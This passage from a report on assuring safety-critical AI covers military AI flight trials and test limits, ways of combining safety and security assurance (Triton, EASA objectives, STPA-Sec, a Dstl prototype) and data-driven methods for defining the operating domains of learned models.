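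DARPA and the US Air Force then moved such programs into the X-62A, a modified F-16. Between December 2022 and September 2023 they made 21 test flights, starting with defensive manoeuvres and progressing to attacks. The aircraft eventually flew against an F-16 flown by a human pilot, and the two came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the AI off, and DARPA reported in April 2024 that they had not needed to during the dogfights.

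This is good evidence that a learned program can control a real fighter close to another aircraft without a pilot having to intervene. It is much weaker evidence about combat, because DARPA did not disclose who won. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights. The flights therefore tested a series of versions, and the later ones were flown less than the total suggests.

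Between 28 May and 3 June 2025, Saab made three flights in Sweden with a Gripen E running Centaur, a program from the German company Helsing. Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft in mock combat beyond visual range and signalled to the pilot when to fire. On the third flight, its opponent was a real Gripen D. Three flights can show that the integration works, but they are too few to estimate how often Centaur would lose.

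France has published less. Dassault Aviation (2026) announced on 22 September that it had tested two AI algorithms in flight on a Rafale, one of its own and one developed with the electronics company Thales. *Dassault Tests Rafale with New AI Technologies for Crew Support* (Satam, 2026) reports that Dassault did not disclose the test configuration or what the algorithms do, beyond supporting the crew. The company considers them mature enough for future upgrades. *Γαλλία — Δύο αλγόριθμοι τεχνητής νοημοσύνης πέταξαν με Rafale*, from the Greek outlet ΠΤΗΣΗ (2026), adds that they have no contract, certification or operational role yet.

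Shephard's *Rafale AI trials highlight shift towards operational fighter testbeds* groups these programmes together because all of them use established fighters instead of waiting for a new generation. This makes the trials more realistic because the sensors, computers and cockpits are largely those that squadrons have. But nobody outside the programmes can compare the results with a ConOps, because that would require knowing the task, the number of runs, how freely the opponent could manoeuvre, and how often the pilot had to correct the software. DLR's drone flights over Cochstedt tested something far simpler, but DLR published the number of images, the limits it had broken and the error rates, so readers can check its conclusion.

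### Few runs, and an enemy who learns

Full trials are expensive, so they are always few. Suppose the army wants to test the convoy device by day and by night, in three kinds of weather and three kinds of terrain, halted and moving, with the jammer on and off. There are 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 72 combinations. A two-week exercise with six runs on each of ten working days provides 60 runs, fewer than one per combination, even if each kind of weather occurs when it is needed.

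Nine well-chosen runs can cover every pair of conditions, such as fog with woodland or darkness with jamming, which leaves 51 for repetition. This technique, called combinatorial testing, is one of those the Department of Defense recommends. It works well if one or two conditions are enough to trigger most faults. Covering every set of three takes at least 18 runs and could still miss a fault that needs four. Showing that a system almost never fails requires far more runs than any exercise provides.

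CNAS suggests that the Pentagon make more trials possible by broadening its safety rules for tests, because the failure of an uncrewed system endangers people differently from the failure of a crewed one. If a drone is allowed to crash on an empty range, the team can fly it more often and closer to its limits. This would help with uncrewed aircraft, but not with the convoy device, whose crew has to be in the vehicle.

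An exercise also measures how the device performs against the tactics the opposing team used that week, but a real enemy will look for the device's weaknesses and share what it finds. If enemy drone pilots change their methods every month and the army needs six months to plan, run and analyse a full trial, the report will describe tactics the enemy has since abandoned.

The Department of Defense accepts that test results can go out of date. It tells test planners to identify which measures they will have to re-evaluate as the threat changes, and program managers to define what will trigger new tests after fielding. It also wants testing to keep pace with model development, with as much automation as possible. These steps are reasonable, but automation mostly speeds up the early stages, where a computer can replay ten thousand recordings overnight. An exercise with a real crew and a determined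 opposing team still takes about as long as it did before.

### Secrecy and pressure to field

Outsiders can seldom examine the results of military trials. In *Britain's military AI revolution*, Overton (2026) lists secrecy among his concerns about human control, along with weak safeguards and reliance on private contractors. The Ministry of Defence says in JSP 936 that the forces must be seen to be ethical, and promises as much transparency as security allows. Security does limit what can be published, because a list of the conditions in which the convoy device fails would help an enemy attack convoys. But independent reviewers with security clearance can still examine the tests. Their work matters more when the public cannot see the results, so the cuts at DOT&E are more serious than they seem from the number of posts lost.

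Urgency can also shorten testing. A week after the June memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks of any revision that speeds up fielding and compresses testing. He noted that the memorandum aims to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis. He argued that hastily fielded systems could cause friendly fire or kill civilians, and that adversaries might provoke such incidents to make the United States lose its bases in allied countries. Gallego wrote before any revision existed, so his letter is evidence of a risk rather than of actual cuts to testing.

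The White House says it revises the directive every year because AI capabilities are changing quickly. The Ministry of Defence similarly wants to adopt AI "at pace" to keep its military edge, and to learn by doing. It argues that this is compatible with assurance because commanders hesitate less to use a system when they have good evidence about it. It also says the forces must not adopt an AI system if the difficulty of assuring it presents too much risk.

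Delaying a military device can do harm on a scale that civil regulators seldom face. If convoys are losing vehicles to drones every week, a warning device that works half the time may be worth having now. This is a good reason to field an imperfect device early, in a few convoys, with close monitoring and crews that know its faults. The army should still run the trial, because until it does, it won't know whether the device works half the time or whether crews who rely on it spot fewer drones than they did before.

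## Separate, coordinated or combined assurance of safety and security

The soldiers who play the enemy in an exercise look for conditions in which the convoy device fails, then create them. Safety engineers in civil industry have seldom had to plan for such an opponent. They ask how often a sensor wears out or an operator misreads a screen, while security engineers ask what an opponent wants and knows, and which parts of the system the opponent can reach. The two groups can spend years on the same waterworks without reading each other's reports.

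### Why the disciplines grew apart

McDermid's *AI Safety and Security* (2025) dates safety engineering to the 1950s and cyber security to the 1960s, when it was mostly about communications. People have long known that an attacker can use a security weakness to cause an accident, but McDermid finds that the two disciplines remain poorly integrated.

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) illustrates the difference between safety and security with the codes that engineers add to messages. To detect random noise, the sender adds a checksum, a short number computed from the message. A randomly garbled message has roughly a 1 in 65,000 chance of passing a 16-bit checksum. But an attacker who rewrites the message can also compute a matching checksum, so the forgery always passes. Detecting the forgery requires a code that also depends on a secret key.

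Rare faults in a model raise the same problem. Suppose the dosing model at the water works proposes a harmful dose for one combination of readings in 10 million. It makes about 105,000 proposals a year, so if combinations occurred at random, the plant would encounter the harmful one about once every 95 years. A safety engineer might reasonably accept that risk. But an intruder who finds the combination and can alter the readings can make the model propose the harmful dose at any time, so the 95-year estimate doesn't apply to an attack.

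The two disciplines also calculate risk differently. *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots* (Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) defines safety risk as the likelihood of a hazard multiplied by its severity. Security risk combines the threat and the attacker's access with a much wider set of losses, including business impact and loss of confidentiality. Theft of plant data may therefore score high as a security risk and zero as a safety risk. In the talk *Rise of the Robots*, Johnson (2021) likens comparing the two kinds of risk to comparing apples and oranges.

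Safety engineers tend to share accident reports so that others can learn from them, while security engineers often keep a weakness secret until it is fixed. Menon and Vidalis, in *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*, say the two fields have complementary aims but different techniques, risk methods and cultures, which makes integrating them complex.

The terms "safety" and "security" are not used consistently. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013), in *Security-Informed Safety*, describe safety as protecting the environment from the system, and security as protecting the system from the environment. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025) notes that AI researchers use "safety" for a much wider range of harms. The Royal Society (2026), introducing a collection of papers on safety-critical AI, defines security to cover inadvertent disturbances as well as malicious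 ones. In a company with separate safety and security departments, the choice of definition could decide which one is responsible for an inadvertent disturbance such as a dirty lens.

### The Triton attack

In 2017, intruders gained access to the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These are separate computers that shut the process down when, for example, pressure gets too high. The intruders installed malware, later named Triton, that could rewrite the controllers' programs. In 2022, US prosecutors announced charges against an employee of a Russian research institute. They allege that the group wanted the plant to run unsafely while appearing normal. Instead, the malware caused a fault, and the controllers shut the plant down.

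Each controller had three processors that compared their results, so that a fault in one would not corrupt the output. This works well against random faults, which seldom affect two processors in the same way at once, but an intruder who loads the same false program into all three gets matching results. The comparison did help at this plant because the intruders' code failed a check between the processors, though a more careful group might have passed it. Staff had also left a key switch on the controllers in the position that permits reprogramming.

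If such a plant needs an emergency shutdown once in ten years, the shutdown system fails once in 1,000 demands, and these events are independent, a dangerous event would occur about once in 10,000 years. But an intruder can disable the shutdown system first and then raise the pressure the same day. A security team that ranks computers by the information on them might put the safety controllers near the bottom, since they hold little worth stealing.

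Four years before the Triton attack, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud warned that engineers could no longer assume a safety system was immune because it was custom-built or disconnected from outside networks. They said this disconnection, or "air gap", was often a myth. The attack is good evidence that they were right about the danger, but weaker evidence about how to organise safety and security work, because a competent security team working alone could have found the key switch and turned it.

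### Separate processes in aviation

Supporters of separate processes can therefore answer that Triton shows a need for better security specialists rather than for safety engineers with a little security knowledge. Few people are expert in both fields, and Johnson notes that industry is already short of qualified security staff. A safety approval may also stand for years, while one newly published vulnerability can invalidate a security assessment in a day, and engineers would not want to reopen the whole safety argument each time. Separate teams can also restrict who reads about vulnerabilities, and it is clear who signed each document.

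Aviation mostly works this way. It has one standard for the aircraft security process (ED-202B/DO-326B) and another for the methods (ED-203A/DO-356A). Both are mature, but applying them still takes interpretation. *ER-042 "Discussions related to Aeronautical Information System Security (AISS) Standards" published* (Papageorgiou, 2026) reports that EUROCAE has answered manufacturers' frequent questions about them. Other rules cover the security of the organisations that design, build and maintain aircraft. According to EASA, these rules start to apply on 16 October 2025 or 22 February 2026, depending on the regulation.

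The draft machine-learning standard, ED-324, follows the same division by leaving information security out of its first issue. The aircraft's security standards still apply, so manufacturers must still consider attackers. But ED-324 has a detailed process for collecting training data and no guidance on who might tamper with them. In July 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE approved a security subgroup to cover certification and later maintenance, with a gap analysis planned as one of its first tasks. EUROCAE lists its report on information security as a draft.

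EASA connects the two processes at fixed points. Since 2020, its specifications for large aircraft and rotorcraft have included objectives for safety risks that arise from security threats. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA adds three objectives for machine learning:

- IS-01: identify the security risks that could affect safety, for the system and for its data sets, including threats specific to machine learning.
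- IS-02: document how the design or the process will reduce those risks.
- IS-03: show that the chosen controls work.

Under IS-01, EASA suggests considering inputs altered to cause a wrong answer (evasion), tampering with data to change what the model learns (poisoning), and repeated queries that reveal how the model behaves (oracle attacks). For the runway aid, the security engineers might worry that a labelling contractor could shift the corner marks on pictures of one airport. To address IS-02, they would log each change to the labels and restrict who can edit them. For IS-03, a colleague could test these controls by trying to get false labels past them.

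In this scheme, security specialists pass on to the safety engineers only the findings that "affect safety", and deal with the rest, such as the theft of customer records, themselves. EASA also observes that some controls specific to machine learning appear to match its learning assurance objectives. It expects applicants to check most of these controls during ordinary verification, so the security team doesn't need a second test programme.

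EASA knows of no protection measures for machine learning that have proved effective in all cases, and it thinks the initial protection may weaken faster than that of standard aviation technology. It therefore wants designs that fail safely and securely under unforeseen attacks. Handing over documents at fixed dates suits these systems poorly, because the security assessment may be out of date before the safety engineers next look at it.

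Industrial control separates safety and security even more cleanly. According to Gleirscher and colleagues, the technical report IEC TR 63069 advocates a security perimeter, inside which engineers do the safety analysis. Security specialists keep intruders out so that safety engineers can concentrate on accidents. The safety analysis may no longer hold if someone gets in, as the Triton attack showed. With a camera-based model, an attacker may not even need to get in, because a pattern painted on the ground beside a runway reaches the neural network through the camera, just as the image of the runway does.

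There is still a case for separate specialists, but this means they need to discuss more than the perimeter. EASA has moved some way in this direction. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA suggests that aviation authorities could set up a central contact or a group of safety, data, cybersecurity and human-factors experts. It also suggests asking applicants how they protect their data sets and how they will detect cyber threats after deployment.

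### Two cases with planned exchanges

Johnson and the safety researcher Tim Kelly developed the Safety-Security Assurance Framework at York to organise such conversations. In their approach, which they call independent co-assurance, safety and security specialists keep their own methods and write their own arguments, but meet at planned synchronisation points to exchange information and settle conflicts. Gleirscher and colleagues place this approach between the extremes of isolated teams that rarely communicate and a single process covering both properties.

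The teams first agree on a vocabulary and on when to meet. At the water works, they would have to decide whether "failure" includes a sensor reporting false values because somebody altered them. They might then schedule meetings after the first list of hazards, before the developers finalize the training data, and before each later change to the model or the network.

Next, the teams work out what they need from each other. To do so, they must know how a finding in one field could affect the other. Johnson lists several kinds of link, which this table illustrates with examples for the water works.

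| From | Link | To | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Contributes to | Hazard | Anyone on the plant network can alter the cloudiness reading, and the model then proposes too little chlorine |
| Safety consequence | Motivates | Attack | The more people a bad dose could harm, the more the works may attract certain attackers |
| Threat | Influences | Safety requirement | Safety engineers ask for a second instrument because the first may report false values |
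| Security control | Conflicts with | Safety requirement | A login screen delays an operator who has to change the dose quickly |

Unlike the other links, the link from consequence to attack goes from safety to security, so people who treat security as an input to safety can easily miss it. A security team that has never read the hazard list doesn't know which equipment an attacker would most like to reach.

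The teams take conflicts to their next meeting, where they have to agree on a trade-off. For the login screen, they might let any operator switch to the dose on the printed chart without logging in, and require a login for every other dose. Operators could then respond quickly in a storm, and an intruder at an unattended desk could only select the dose on the chart. Neither team would be likely to propose this alone, because the security team doesn't know how quickly the dose has to change and the safety team doesn't know who can reach the desk.

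The teams then state what they have jointly shown. In Johnson's example of an insulin pump, they claim to have mitigated all identified attack vectors leading to dangerously low blood sugar from excess insulin. Researchers had found that one pump sent its messages unencrypted, had a weak link with its remote control, and had no protection against replayed messages. An attacker could therefore record a command to deliver insulin and send it again. The security case describes how the designers fixed each weakness, and the safety case cites that work in the argument about overdoses.

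The word "identified" limits the claim to attacks that somebody thought of, and too little insulin would need a separate claim. Johnson devotes a second part of the framework to the people and organisations involved, which starts from the possibility that the teams' model of causes is wrong.

This approach is attractive because a company can adopt it without retraining everybody. Johnson argues that the choice of analysis method doesn't matter as long as the teams can justify it and deliver the information in time. But everything then depends on the meetings. Johnson leaves open when to call one, how to know that the joint analysis has gone far enough, how to make the trade-offs, and who is accountable for the result. If someone finds a weakness a week after a meeting and the next is in six months, the two cases may contradict each other in the meantime.

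A British code of practice from the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), produced with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), has a similar purpose. It gives managers and engineers shared principles for coordinating safety and security, and leaves them to choose the analysis. Johnson lists it among existing approaches, alongside the security standards for cars and aircraft. Such principles help most in organisations where nobody has yet been asked to bring the safety and security teams together.

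### A single case that includes the attacker

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud bring security into the safety case itself. They start with an outline case for a device such as a smart sensor or an infusion pump and ask how an attacker would affect each claim. They then look for security controls that could support the weakened claims, check how those controls affect the design, and repeat the process. The hazards stay the same, but the judgement of how likely each is to cause an accident may change.

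Some claims in a safety case need more support once the case also covers security. A safety case for the dosing model would normally describe the river, the plant and the operators. A security-informed case must also describe the attackers it assumes, including their resources and access. If it claims that the works will install the same model that the testers examined, it must also address the possibility that someone could swap the file on the way. Safety engineers already have to justify trusting their software tools, and would also have to ask whether a tool could be made to insert malicious code or hide a finding.

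Claims about the future change most when security is considered. Engineers can often predict how a pump will wear, but attackers get better equipment and learn from each other, so protection that is adequate on the first day may not be in year ten. Bloomfield and colleagues say this could affect how long the equipment should stay in service. They also add a claim about confidentiality, because leaked details of a device or the project that built it could help an attacker.

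A single assurance case doesn't have to treat every risk together. The three researchers divide the claim that a system is "safe and secure" into issues of security only, issues of safety only, and issues of both. At the water works, stolen customer bills are a security issue, a missing handrail is a safety issue, and the altered cloudiness reading is both. A combined argument is worth the effort for issues of this last kind.

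The strongest reason for a single assurance case is that it leaves no gap between two documents. If the safety argument relies on the network being closed to outsiders, somebody must support that claim in the same case, where a reviewer can see whether the evidence is there. Ziring, a technical director at the US National Security Agency, similarly argues in *AI Security and AI Safety Need a Common System Engineering Approach* that engineers should consider both safety and security from the initial design, or even model training, through to operation.

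Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge some of the serious difficulties. They expect it to be hard to show that security risks are as low as reasonably practicable, the test that British safety law applies. An engineer applying that test compares the cost of a further precaution with the harm it would probably prevent, but attacks have no stable frequency from which to estimate that harm. The researchers also expect trade-offs between security functions and the device's reliability, and more testing to show that failures don't spread between the security functions and the rest of the device.

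Another problem is deciding who may read a combined case. Haddon-Cave wanted front-line staff to help write safety cases because they know what goes wrong day to day. But a combined case also describes how to attack the plant, so its owners will want as few people as possible to read it. They could keep the sensitive parts in a restricted annex, but they would then have two documents again, and somebody would have to keep them consistent.

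### STPA-Sec on the chlorine loop

Engineers can also combine the safety and security analyses that precede the assurance case. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats a system as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback. Analysts look for commands that would be unsafe in some situation, whether or not any part has broken. Gleirscher and colleagues consider this its main advantage over methods that examine each function in turn, because a system can become unsafe even when every part meets its requirements. STPA-Sec also looks for deliberate causes of unsafe commands.

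The loss to avoid at the water works is people falling ill from the water. One hazard that leads to this loss is water leaving the works with too little chlorine. The control loop runs from the cloudiness sensor through the model, the operator and the controller to the valve, and the chlorine analyser reports the result 15 minutes later.

Suppose a storm muddies the river, raising the chlorine the water needs from 1.2 to 2 milligrams per litre. STPA distinguishes four ways a command can be unsafe, and analysts using STPA-Sec then look for both accidental and deliberate causes.

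| Unsafe command | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody raises the dose | Dirt blocks the cloudiness sensor | An intruder holds the reading at yesterday's value |
| The operator lowers the dose while the river is muddy | A technician has swapped two sensor cables | An intruder changes the values on the operator's screen |
| The increase comes an hour late | A data link is overloaded | An intruder delays the messages |
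| The higher dose ends while the river is still muddy | The controller restarts with an old setting | An intruder resends an earlier command |

The analysts then write a constraint for each row. For the first, they could require the plant to raise an alarm when the cloudiness reading disagrees with a second instrument on a separate connection, which covers both the dirt and the intruder. If the teams had worked separately, the safety team might have scheduled weekly cleaning and the security team might have encrypted the sensor's messages, but each measure addresses only one of the two causes.

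The existing rule that no reading may be over two minutes old catches a sensor that has stopped sending. It offers little protection against the cause in the first row's third column, because an intruder who can write a false value can probably write a recent timestamp next to it. Engineers are more likely to notice this when both causes of a frozen value are in the same table.

The method's results depend heavily on the analyst's expertise, as Gleirscher and colleagues say of all structured risk analysis. An analyst who draws the loop without the laptop that the maintenance contractor connects twice a year will miss the attacks that start there. Theft of plant data disturbs no command at the time, so the analysis will cover it only if the analysts count disclosure as a loss. The loop above also begins with a finished model. To include the training data, the analysts would have to draw another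 loop, in which developers adjust the model according to test results that an intruder could alter.

### Shared data and shared tests

Machine learning makes the separation harder to maintain because safety and security specialists now depend on the same materials. McDermid writes that it brings both disciplines new challenges, separately and jointly, as well as opportunities. Training data are the clearest example. They partly replace detailed requirements, which makes them safety evidence, and anyone who can change them can change the system's behaviour. EASA recognises this by applying IS-01 to data sets as well as to the system.

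A check designed to find accidental errors may miss deliberate tampering. Suppose an attacker falsifies the labels on 50 of the runway aid's 50,000 training pictures. A reviewer who inspects 500 pictures at random has about a 60% chance of seeing none of the false labels, and would need to inspect about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. One wrong label in 1,000 would probably be an excellent rate if the errors were random. But random errors would mislead the network in different ways, whereas the attacker can choose 50 pictures that all teach it the same wrong thing.

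Some controls serve both safety and security. After the safety reviewers approve the data, the developers can compute a cryptographic fingerprint of the whole set and check it again before training. A match shows that nobody has altered the pictures since the review or accidentally loaded an older version. EASA says the applicant should also protect the integrity of data that the system records in service, because the continuing safety assessment relies on them.

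Robustness tests can also serve both cases, with some care. A tester might make 10,000 small random changes to a runway picture and find that the network misplaces the runway for one of them. The safety engineer can record an error rate of 0.01% for such changes, while the security engineer learns that a harmful change exists and that an attacker could search for it. According to the Royal Society's introduction, all AI classifiers seem to be susceptible to images that look unchanged to people but mislead the model.

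The teams could therefore share the pictures, equipment and test software, but would still need different pass criteria. The safety case needs disturbances in the proportions that occur in use, while the security case needs a determined search for the worst disturbance. EASA supports such sharing. It points applicants to its guidance on adversarial test cases for checking protection against evasion, and gives the STRIP technique as an example of a check for poisoning before the model enters service.

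Johnson's study of an autonomous infusion pump describes another hazard that neither test would reveal. An attack could force the pump to hand control back to the nurse, who may be busy with another patient. This can be dangerous even when the model's answers are correct. To identify the hazard, someone has to know both how an attacker could trigger the handover and what the nurse is doing at the time.

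None of this requires a single assurance case, but it makes complete separation hard to defend for a learned component. Two teams that never communicate would both have to examine the same data, and each could assume that the other had checked who can edit it. At a minimum, the teams need to review the data and plan robustness tests together. Whether they also need a common argument depends more on how far the safety claims rely on security controls.

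### A British defence prototype

UK defence has tried the combined approach on a small scale. Under its Secure by Design policy, the Ministry of Defence asks teams to consider security from the start, but the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) found no tools or worked examples that linked this to safety and human factors. Dstl hired a supplier to build a prototype, which its *Cyber Security Advisory* (2025) describes.

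Dstl was concerned that decisions in one field cause problems in another. On the railways, for instance, an attack that degrades a signalling service deprives signallers and drivers of information they need for safety. Staff then improvise, their workload rises, and they make more mistakes. Security controls can have such effects without an attack, if badly chosen encryption slows a system down or adds steps to a task.

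The supplier extended CAIRIS, an open-source program that records tasks, assets, threats and requirements and the links between them. The additions let users break a task into steps, note what might impair people's performance at each step, and record failures, hazards and accidents. Dstl also required support for STPA. Users of the prototype start with the concept of use and the people involved, then describe the tasks and data flows. They then analyse safety and security concerns and write requirements, with different specialists contributing at the same time.

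Dstl chose the test case so that the supplier could not pick a convenient one. It concerned an imaginary drone, Pandora, that delivers ammunition, batteries and medicine to troops, and a phone application for tracking the deliveries. Safety and security both worked from the sponsor's short list of unacceptable losses, which were death or injury, the loss of a drone, and unauthorised disclosure of information about ammunition deliveries.

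In about a week of work, the supplier produced 10 key user requirements, 16 user requirements, 23 requirements for human factors and safety, and 8 for security. Dstl compared them with points it had prepared under headings such as training and equipment. The requirements covered all the points on organisation, between 50% and 69% under five other headings, and none of those on doctrine. Dstl believes that better access to defence experts, better time management and more quality checks would have raised these figures significantly.

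The faults are more informative than the percentages. Several requirements, including one for detecting false satellite-navigation signals, were for the drone instead of the phone application. Dstl advises teams to pass such findings to whoever is responsible for the other system. Some security requirements included a solution too early, such as a particular encryption method, when users only needed their messages to be protected. Specialists were sometimes confused about what colleagues from other disciplines meant by "risk", although they were using the same program.

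One engineer worked at another site and could not use the prototype. Under time pressure, colleagues put the engineer's contributions straight into the final document, and as a result some of the links between requirements and failures were wrong. This is a practical reason not to rely on a single shared model, which works only if every specialist can use it. A large project will usually have some who can't. Dstl recommends stating which skills the work requires and including routine checks.

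*Secure-by-design through Integrated Security, Safety and Human Factors* (Thron, Ki-Aries and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the same prototype. It reports that significant requirements emerged where the disciplines met. For example, the analysis identified security controls that would add to people's workload during urgent tasks. Some of these findings would not have been evident without the extra work on safety and human factors. The complete risk diagram was too complex to show legibly in a small figure, which suggests that reviewers would struggle with the diagram for a larger system.

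This is reasonable evidence that a small team can do a combined analysis quickly and find conflicts early, but it comes from one supplier and one imaginary product, and the evaluation was qualitative. People from the organisations that built the prototype and from Dstl, which paid for it, co-wrote the paper, so it doesn't independently confirm the advisory. Thron and colleagues also conclude that the process made late redesign less likely, but the project ended with a requirements document, before any design existed. The test case also had no learned component.

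Neither account of the prototype reports a comparison with separate teams or with two linked cases. Nor do Johnson, Gleirscher and colleagues, or Bloomfield and colleagues report a trial that compared the three approaches on the same system. Their examples show that each method can work, but not which one finds the most dangerous interactions on the same budget. To find out, a sponsor could give several teams the same plant description with a dozen known conflicts hidden in it, assign each team one of the approaches, and count the conflicts found and the hours spent. The sponsor could then announce a new weakness in one of the plant's sensors and measure how long each team takes to update its argument.

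## Whether a written operating domain covers what the model responds to

Safety and security teams start from the same written description of where the system will operate, as do the people who collect training data, set a monitor's limits or plan an exercise. The description uses human terms such as rain, fog and runway width. The network in the runway aid receives 786,432 numbers, three for each pixel, and its output depends on patterns in them. Two images that a person would label "light fog" may contain quite different patterns.

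### The argument from York

In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a position paper for the 2024 SAFECOMP safety conference, Ryan and McDermid argue that relying too much on the human description of the operating domain gives engineers false confidence and lets safety problems through. They start with conventional equipment such as a pump, which engineers can build for a stated temperature range and fit with a simple sensor that detects when the temperature leaves it. The pump's operator also understands the conditions much as the designers did, and so can notice when something is wrong. An autonomous system that relies on a learned model lacks both the simple sensor check and an operator who shares the designers' understanding.

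The model's actual domain is the set of inputs on which it works well, and it may have gaps that the written domain does not. Ryan and McDermid accept that a more detailed description, more edge cases and more training data will close some of these gaps. But they think the underlying mismatch will remain, and that the effort may not be worthwhile.

One of their examples is a widely used image-recognition network that labelled street art on a building as a bus. Another is the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an automated test car hit a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. The car's software repeatedly changed its classification of the pedestrian and lost the information about where they were heading. The crash is fairly weak support for the argument, because "a person pushing a bicycle" is easy to write down, and a list that included it might have prompted the developers to collect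 pictures of people doing so.

Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* reports that a network trained to detect aircraft identified a traffic cone as a helicopter. Its training pictures showed the Robinson R66, whose rotor sits on a pylon with a similar triangular shape. An expert listing the detector's operating conditions would think of haze and distance, but would be unlikely to think of triangular shapes.

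Ryan and McDermid propose that developers still design the model from the written domain, then examine the trained model to find the conditions in which it actually works. Safety engineers would look for ways to protect the whole system against each gap between the written and actual domains. They would ask for more training only if the risk was severe and they had no better remedy. Monitors would check for departures from the actual domain, since fog may affect a pilot more than it affects the network, or less.

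The proposal is less developed than the criticism. Someone has to translate the model's internal workings into terms that safety engineers can use, and retraining may change the actual domain enough to require a new safety analysis. Ryan and McDermid say they are unsure how feasible the proposal is. The traffic cone example modestly supports it, because methods for explaining a network's outputs can reveal errors of this kind, but finding one doesn't show how many remain. Pilots will always need limits they can understand, so some form of written domain has to exist.

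### Sorting data by their place in the domain

Aviation engineers have tried to tie the written domain more closely to the data. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, by Kaakai and three colleagues, describes a domain much as EASA does, by the ranges and frequencies of its parameters. The parameters cover the environment, the aircraft's operation and the health of its equipment, such as whether the system must cope with a failed sensor. The paper then sorts data by where they fall relative to the domain and derives requirements from each category. Kaakai and colleagues intended the categories for the joint SAE and EUROCAE standard.

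One example is a flight envelope, the set of altitudes and speeds at which an aircraft should function. An ML constituent for takeoff has an operational design domain (ODD) from Mach 0 to 0.4, where Mach is the aircraft's speed divided by the local speed of sound, and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. Its model has a smaller domain that starts at sea level, because there is too little data on takeoffs from lower airfields.

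| Category | Meaning | Example for the takeoff model | What the developers should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the domain | Mach 0.2 at 3,000 feet | Show that the model generalises from its training data |
| Edge case | One parameter is at its limit | Mach 0.1 at sea level | Show correct behaviour, and monitor for extreme values |
| Feasible corner case | Several parameters are at their limits | Mach 0.4 at sea level | Do the same, and provide a fallback |
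| Infeasible corner case | The limits cannot occur together | Mach 0 at 15,000 feet, where no airport has a runway | Keep it out of the training data |
| Outlier | Outside the domain | Mach 0.5 | Keep it out of training, and check in service whether the domain is too narrow |
| Inlier | A data error puts an outside point inside | A scaling error turns 20,000 feet into 2,000 | Compare independent inputs |
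| Novelty | Inside only because the domain lacks a parameter | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet in unusually warm air | Search for missing parameters during development |

An input's category depends on whether the engineers are using the model's domain or the constituent's. Mach 0.4 at 1,300 feet below sea level is an outlier for the model but a feasible corner case for the constituent, so the constituent has to recognise this input, keep it from the model and handle it another way. Mach 0.5 raises a different problem, because heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during takeoff. The manufacturer must either exclude these aircraft or admit that it missed a requirement.

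Novelty data come closest to the York argument. The domain in the example omits air temperature, so the model receives a Mach number that looks ordinary and gives an answer suited to other conditions. (The numbers are notional, and real temperature changes affect the Mach number much less.) Kaakai and colleagues acknowledge that a runtime monitor may be unable to detect such data, since engineers who knew what to look for would already have made it a parameter. An output monitor may still help if the model's answer falls outside its permitted range.

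This reply is useful for a model with a few measured inputs. An engineer who asks what else affects a Mach number will soon think of temperature. With a camera, the missing parameter may be a texture or shape with no everyday name, so experts are less likely to identify it when asked. A team can use the categories to decide how to handle a case it has recognised, but the hardest category consists of cases it can't recognise. When Kaakai and colleagues wrote, they were relying largely on committee agreement to validate the approach, along with industry trials on uses such as collision avoidance.

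### Deriving the domain from recordings

Another reply is to let recorded operations define the conditions. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, describe a method developed at DLR. It treats each recorded state, such as one combination of altitude and speed, as a point in a space with one dimension per parameter:

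1. The developers set aside some of the recorded states for calibration and merge near-duplicates among the rest.
2. The software puts a smooth bump, called a kernel, on each remaining state. The bump's height αᵢ(x) is 1 at the state itself and falls towards 0 with distance. Its width depends on how far apart neighbouring states are, and isolated states get narrower bumps.
3. The software combines the bumps into one score, α(x) = 1 − ∏(1 − αᵢ(x)). A point where two bumps each have a height of 0.5 therefore scores 0.75.
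4. If the developers supply states that should be outside the domain, the software shrinks the bumps that contribute most there until the score is below a chosen limit.
5. The software uses the calibration states to set the threshold for membership, so that a future state from the same source has at most a chosen chance, such as 10%, of wrongly falling outside.

The team first tested the method on artificial domains of known shape and compared it with the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the points. The score is the area the true and estimated shapes share, divided by the area they cover together. With 1,000 points and a fixed threshold of 0.5, the method scored 0.86 on two separate discs and 0.78 on a curved band, while the hull scored 0.49 and 0.34. On a ring, the method and the hull scored about the same. In a five-dimensional test, the same threshold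 wrongly accepted 86% of the points outside the domain, so the calibration in step 5 matters a great deal.

The team then applied the method to data from two experimental collision-avoidance systems, one giving vertical advice (622,110 recorded states) and the other horizontal (385,925). More than 99% of the check points the method accepted were inside the domains experts had specified. At the 10% setting, however, it accepted only 59% and 46% of the check points inside those domains, because the recordings included no states from large parts of them.

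Another test excluded vertical encounters in which the aircraft were within 300 feet of each other in altitude and at most eight seconds from their closest approach. The hull wrongly accepted 55% of new points from this region, compared with 4.2% for the new method. Supplying known points from the region as counterexamples reduced the new method's rate to 0.55%.

These are good results for describing where data exist, particularly since the same data always produce the same domain, whatever their order. But Christensen and colleagues warn that the domain does not show which conditions are safe. It includes dangerous conditions that occurred during recording and omits legitimate ones that nobody recorded. They offer the method as a supplement to expert knowledge.

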